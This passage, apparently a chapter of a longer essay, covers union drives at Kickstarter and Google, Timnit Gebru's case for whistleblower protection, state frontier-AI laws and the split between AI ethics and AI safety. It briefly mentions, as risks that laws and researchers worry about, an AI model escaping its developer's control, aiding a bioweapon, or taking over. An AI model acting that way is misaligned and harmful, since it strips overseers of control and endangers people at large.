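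In September Kickstarter fired two of the organizers, Clarissa Redwine and Taylor Moore, within eight days. It also laid off a third organizer. The union filed a charge with the NLRB alleging that Kickstarter had dismissed employees to discourage union activity. Glaser was the first to obtain the charge. Kickstarter said that Redwine and Moore had performed poorly. Hasan told staff that the company had given raises to 14 open supporters of the union since March and promoted three of them, according to Slashdot's *Kickstarter Defends Firings As Not Anti-Union, But Strong Criticism Continues*.

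The raises are some evidence against a purge of union supporters, but a company that wanted to stop a union would be more likely to target its leaders. Five current and former employees who knew about one of the dismissals told Glaser that managers had not followed their normal procedure, according to Current Affairs' *Kickstarter’s Union-Busting Hurts Its Project Creators* (2019). This is stronger evidence than the raises, because an employer with a real performance problem usually has warnings on file. Such retaliation is also common. Jacobin's *A Union Is an Equalization of Power* (2019) puts an organizer's chance of losing their job during a US union drive at between one in five and one in seven.

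The union drive continued after the firings. By October 2, most of the staff supported the union, according to the workers' oral history (Engelberg Center, *Chapter 8*). Management again refused to recognize it, and on February 18, 2020, the employees voted to unionize. Kickstarter told KQED (2020) that it respected their decision. It later paid one of the two fired organizers about $36,000 in back pay to settle, but still denied firing them over the union.

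Their recognized union allowed the employees to make Kickstarter negotiate. They went on strike in October 2025 after talks on a new contract stalled. Columbia News Service's *Kickstarter Employees Fired In Retaliation for Strike, Union Says* calls the 42-day strike the longest so far by the new technology unions. The employees won a guaranteed four-day week and a minimum salary tied to the cost of living. The contract also protects workers against being replaced by AI, according to the office of the Brooklyn Borough President, who supported the union. Kickstarter cannot change these terms on its own while the contract lasts, whereas Google was able to rewrite its AI principles alone.

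On February 11, 2026, Kickstarter told at least seven unionized employees that it was eliminating their roles. It dismissed four and offered the other three jobs outside the union. The company called this a restructuring, and the union called it retaliation for the strike and filed two more charges with the NLRB. Seth Goldstein, a lawyer who had represented Redwine and Moore, was not surprised that the company had waited three months, because acting at once would have looked like retaliation. His reasoning would make either timing suspicious. Better evidence of retaliation is that nearly everyone affected belonged to the union, although Kickstarter also moved one employee from a non-union role into a union one.

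### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google's employees instead formed the Alphabet Workers Union, which went public in January 2021 with about 230 members and had 900 by April. It is a minority union, meaning it lacks majority support or official recognition, so it cannot make Google negotiate. Members pay 1 percent of their total compensation in dues. Unlike most unions, the union admits both Google employees and contractors, who formally work for other companies.

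Janice Fine, a labor researcher at Rutgers, told Abril that the union could still expose unethical projects, organize work stoppages and help governments with antitrust investigations. Google's employees had already done some of this without a union, most successfully over Project Maven. A union adds dues, paid staff and lawyers that employees can draw on in later protests. The same legal protections apply "with or without a union", according to Princeton University's *Labor battles at Google* (2020), so Platformer's *Google gets organized* overstated the difference when it predicted that the union would give members "real legal protections".

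The union's first success was for Shannon Wait, the data center technician suspended over the Facebook post about a water bottle. Wait had also asked managers about late hazard pay. The union filed a charge accusing Google and the contractor that employed her of trying to stop workers from discussing their pay. Wait returned to work with back pay and a new bottle about two weeks later, before the NLRB had ruled.

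The union also objected to Margaret Mitchell's suspension, but it could not save her job. Two cases are limited evidence, but they differ in an obvious way. Wait's case was about discussing pay, which labor law protects, and Google lost almost nothing by giving her back her job. Mitchell's dispute was about Google's treatment of a researcher who had criticized its technology, and Google said she had taken confidential documents.

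### The case against relying on workers

Hasan argued that a union is "inherently adversarial" and would set Kickstarter back. His objection has some merit, since a 42-day strike is costly for everyone, but the employees walked out only after contract talks had stalled.

Low membership is a more serious problem. The Alphabet union's 900 members were less than 1 percent of the company's employees, and the tech journalist Adrianne Jeffries called it "relatively toothless". Contractors also risk having their jobs moved abroad. In 2019 about 80 contract workers at a Google office in Pittsburgh voted to join the United Steelworkers, and according to Redwine, quoted in Platformer, the company that employed them soon moved their jobs to Poland.

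The law does little to deter employers from breaking it, because the NLRB cannot impose fines and a case can take years. An employer may consider $36,000 a reasonable price for weakening a union by firing an organizer, even though the tactic failed at Kickstarter.

Employees also have less leverage when jobs are scarce. Google's engineers won the argument over Maven in 2018, when companies competed hard to hire them. Since then the industry has gone through mass layoffs, and The Nation's *How Mass Layoffs Changed Working in Tech* (2026) describes its workers as "barely hanging on". But job insecurity has also spurred unionization, according to Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 44 organizers in the US technology industry. Workers may therefore be more eager to organize when they are easiest to replace.

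The remaining objection is that employees don't represent the public. Many Google employees own shares in its parent company and gain when it wins a military contract. Employees also disagree with each other about what is fair, as Damore and the organizers of Sojourn did when both thought they were defending fairness. The union's supporters could also hurt outsiders. The Post Millennial's *Twitter mobs are ruining Kickstarter projects* argued that calls to boycott Kickstarter would cost inventors their funding, though its example was a project that had already raised 87 percent of its goal.

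US labor law widens the gap. An employer has to negotiate with a recognized union over pay, hours and working conditions, but it can usually refuse to discuss what it sells and to whom. Kickstarter's employees clashed with management partly over what the site should publish, but the best-known gains from their strike are a shorter work week, better pay and job protection. A union supported by every engineer at Google could demand the same things, but Google would probably not have to negotiate over whether the Pentagon can use Gemini.

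Glaser gave organizers a good deal of attention. On Slate's *Tech Workers Fight Back*, she and Oremus asked Paige Panter, a product manager who volunteered with the Tech Workers Coalition, how the employee activism had started and where it might lead. But Glaser is not known to have said whether unions can control what technology companies build.

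## Outside regulation and the division between AI ethics and AI safety

A legislature can restrict what a company sells, which a union usually cannot bargain over. Glaser campaigned for binding rules on radio and broadband, but she is not known to have commented on any AI law. That includes her time as a fellow at Harvard, where according to Just Tech she worked on the Technology and Social Change Project under the researcher Joan Donovan. She came closest to giving a view on AI regulation in a column for Slate.

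### Glaser on Facebook's face database

Glaser (2019), a column published on July 9, 2019, concerns the facial recognition software, a form of AI, that Facebook used to suggest whom to tag in a photo. San Francisco had just banned its police from using facial recognition, and members of Congress from both parties were worried about government use. Glaser wrote that it would be "a mistake" not to give private surveillance similar scrutiny, partly because government surveillance so often relies on data that companies collect.

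Glaser also explained why she did not trust Facebook with the database. She wrote that the company had broken promises about users' data and had acted against discriminatory advertising only "after it became a public embarrassment". Here she expresses doubt about self-regulation in her own words, which is firmer evidence of her view than anything in her coverage of Google, but she is writing about one company with an unusually bad record. She proposed no rule, and by "scrutiny" she could have meant a hearing or a newspaper investigation as easily as a statute.

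Glaser thought one existing rule might explain why Facebook had used the software only for tagging. Under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, the company needed users' "affirmative express consent" before it went beyond their privacy settings. Two weeks later, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about a month of its revenue, partly for breaching that agreement. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who voted against the settlement, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC’s Facebook Saga* (2022) that the commission had sought a good headline instead of investigating fully or demanding significant changes to how Facebook harvested data.

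An Illinois law on biometric data may have done more. It lets individuals sue, so users did not have to persuade anyone at Facebook that they were right. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in November 2021 it shut down the tagging system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company attributed the decision to public concern and unclear regulation and did not mention the lawsuit, so it is uncertain how much the law contributed.

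### Gebru's case for whistleblower protection

An in-house ethics team has to ask for information, as Google's did when it wanted to test Waymo's cars. Outsiders also have to ask, unless a law requires companies to provide it. IBM and Microsoft let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, test their facial recognition systems for accuracy and bias, but Amazon refused, according to *What Comes After Big Tech’s Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?* by the government watchdog group POGO. A legislature could have made the test a condition of selling to the police.

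Whistleblower protection laws shield people who report wrongdoing from dismissal or other punishment. Two days before she left Google, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on similar protections for AI ethics researchers, according to The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers*. A week after her departure, she told VentureBeat that she was trying to think of what could be done from outside "because nothing else is working".

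By 2021 she had a fuller argument, which Brown's *Ex-Google researcher* reported from a conference at MIT. She worried about which researchers last at large technology companies. "If you survive," she said, it may be because you are not probing anything the company finds important. If she is right, the researchers who remain will tend to be those whose findings pose little threat to the company, and published research will look healthier to the public than it is. Besides whistleblower protection, she wanted stronger laws against discrimination, because people from marginalized groups are often the first to notice that a product harms them. She also wanted labor law that would let AI researchers organize against work they think is going badly wrong.

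The law did little for Gebru in 2020. On the day she left Google, the NLRB accused the company of illegally dismissing workers who had helped organize protests (Fortune, 2020). Labor law protects workers who act together, as those organizers had, but Gebru's dispute was about a research paper. Much of US whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, whereas her paper argued that a legal technology could do harm and did not accuse Google of breaking any law. In March 2021 a group of Google employees asked state and national lawmakers to close this gap, according to *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers* (Schweller, 2021). Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, called existing law "totally insufficient" and feared that companies would hire the most talented critics and then silence them.

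A law protecting researchers as Gebru requested would be difficult to write. Managers reject research for good reasons as well as bad ones, and Dean's stated objections to her paper were about its scholarship. If every rejected researcher could claim protection, companies would find it hard to turn down poor papers. A law that covered only some kinds of harm would have to define them.

### Three state laws and the Gebru test

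State legislators have since focused on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

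New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The audits begin in 2028.

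None of the three would have helped Gebru. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and GPT-3, the best-known large language model of 2020, used roughly 1/300 as many.

Google is well over the threshold now, so it is fairer to imagine the same dispute happening today. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include someone who studies bias. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon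 or escaping its developer's control. Prejudiced search results and high electricity use are not listed. Finally, the act protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but Gebru wanted to publish at a conference.

New York's publication and reporting requirements and Illinois's audits apply to how the company handles severe risks. They would give a researcher few legal grounds to resist a manager who wanted a paper on bias withdrawn.

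California's law would protect a different Google employee much better. If a safety tester found that the company had released a model without a biological weapons test it had promised in its published framework, the tester could tell the attorney general, and Google could not lawfully punish them for it.

These laws make self-regulation enforceable more than they replace it, because the company still writes the framework. A developer in California can weaken its framework, as Google weakened its AI principles, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also risks a penalty if it violates the version in force. These requirements do little for the employees who objected to Google's classified work for the Pentagon, because SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

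### Capture, cost and harms the laws miss

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In September 2019 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told reporters that the company was drafting laws on facial recognition, a technology it was selling to the police. The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted a ban instead, arguing that Amazon and Microsoft were trying to fool Congress with "regulation" (Common Dreams, 2019). The industry's political spending has grown since then, and Schneier and Sanders (2026) wrote in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections.

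Large companies can also gain from rules they did not write. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a company of Facebook's size has the resources to comply with more rules, while a smaller company just starting out might struggle. Reason, a libertarian magazine, took this as a sign that technology giants welcome regulation because it holds back competitors. This is a good objection to rules that apply to every company, but a weaker one to New York's act, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

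*Law Proofing the Future*, a January 2026 law journal article, goes further and cites regulatory capture among the reasons why the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves. Statutes aimed at each new technology can become outdated, but without any law, companies write all of their own rules, which people worried about capture presumably want to avoid. In *We Already Have Everything We Need to Regulate AI*, the labor writer Hamilton Nolan accepts that lobbyists may weaken AI laws and proposes unions as a second line of defense.

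The cost of compliance is probably modest for companies this large. A framework takes staff time, an audit takes more, and a developer that operates in both California and New York has to meet two reporting deadlines. The penalties are modest too. In 2024 Alphabet took in $1 million about every minute and a half, so a fine of that size is unlikely to change what Google does, though publicity or a court case that reveals documents might.

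*Self-Supervision* (2023), a Harvard Law Review essay about social media, argues that companies should regulate themselves more seriously because many promising bills will never become law. Its historical example is a plan by American broadcasters in the early 1960s to cap advertisements per hour, which the government forbade as anticompetitive. This is a reason to let companies restrain themselves while legislators argue, but not to leave them unsupervised afterward.

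The most damaging objection to these laws, given Glaser's reporting, is that they miss nearly everything she reported on at Google. When an HR department responds to a complaint about racism by suggesting medical leave, it creates no catastrophic risk. April Curley and her fellow plaintiffs won their settlement with ordinary discrimination claims. Illinois has at least passed laws on both catastrophic risk and discrimination. Since January 2026, another of its laws, HB 3773, has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal. But it would not protect a researcher who found such discrimination in a product her employer sold.

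### How ethics and safety became rivals

The narrow scope of the state frontier laws reflects the priorities of AI safety more than those of AI ethics. Researchers in the two traditions had worked mostly separately for years, and after 2020 they began to treat each other as competitors. *Stochastic Parrots* set out the ethics case against large language models, which worried safety researchers for different reasons.

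The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major objected that it exaggerated what the systems could do and overlooked harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. They published their statement through DAIR, the institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google. DAIR has raised more than $3.7 million, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*. Two months after the letter, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and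 taking over.

The best argument for putting present harms first is that the victims already exist. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to security footage. A regulator can investigate a case like that, find out who was responsible and order a remedy, which is impossible for a disaster that has not happened. Critics who put present harms first also suspect that talk of extinction helps the companies by advertising how powerful their products are. The industry's history gives them some support. The writer Paul Ford, in a New York Times essay quoted in New Savanna's *A case for regulating AI* (2026), argued that ethics, more than greed, had produced the present situation, because the founders of the big laboratories had set out to stop a dangerous superintelligence.

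Safety researchers reply that some harms can't be put right afterward. A court can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest, but if a system escapes human control or helps to start a pandemic, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Removing bias would not prevent these harms, since a model could treat every group fairly and still be dangerous. Models have improved since 2021, when it was easy to answer that such systems were far away, and that answer is now much harder to defend.

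Much of the dispute depends on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophes but remained just as worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but it is less informative about legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have to divide a budget.

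Glaser has taken no known side, and most of her reporting came before the quarrel reached a wide audience.

### The resignations of 2026

People in both AI ethics and AI safety distrust companies that judge themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks from entrenched inequality to human extinction and argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. Google employees had asked for similar protection in 2021, after the company removed two ethics researchers. In an Ipsos poll cited by The New York Review of Books, 83 percent of Americans did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, and the view was common in both parties.

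In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger judged current models low-risk but conceded much of Coxon's warning about extinction, personally putting the chance that it happens within a decade at more than 10 percent.

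David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

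Coxon and Robinson resigned in protest, as Liguori did at DeepMind that autumn over military contracts. Neither Coxon nor Robinson is known to have accused the company of punishing them. Gebru, Mitchell and Stapleton described retaliation, and Google disputed their accounts. A law against retaliation protects an employee's job, so it does little for someone who quits. A resignation is also weaker evidence of how a company treats its critics, although it may be strong evidence of what a well-informed employee believes.

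On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Gebru, by contrast, wanted critics to be able to stay. Bengio's advice could also make California's law harder to enforce, because the law relies on someone inside the company noticing that a promised test never took place. If the employees most likely to report this have left, the attorney general may never find out. But employees who stay contribute to the systems they fear and lend the company their reputations. Turner lobbied inside DeepMind for two months and did not stop the Pentagon deal. People who leave can campaign for stricter laws, but their knowledge of the company's newest models soon goes out of date.
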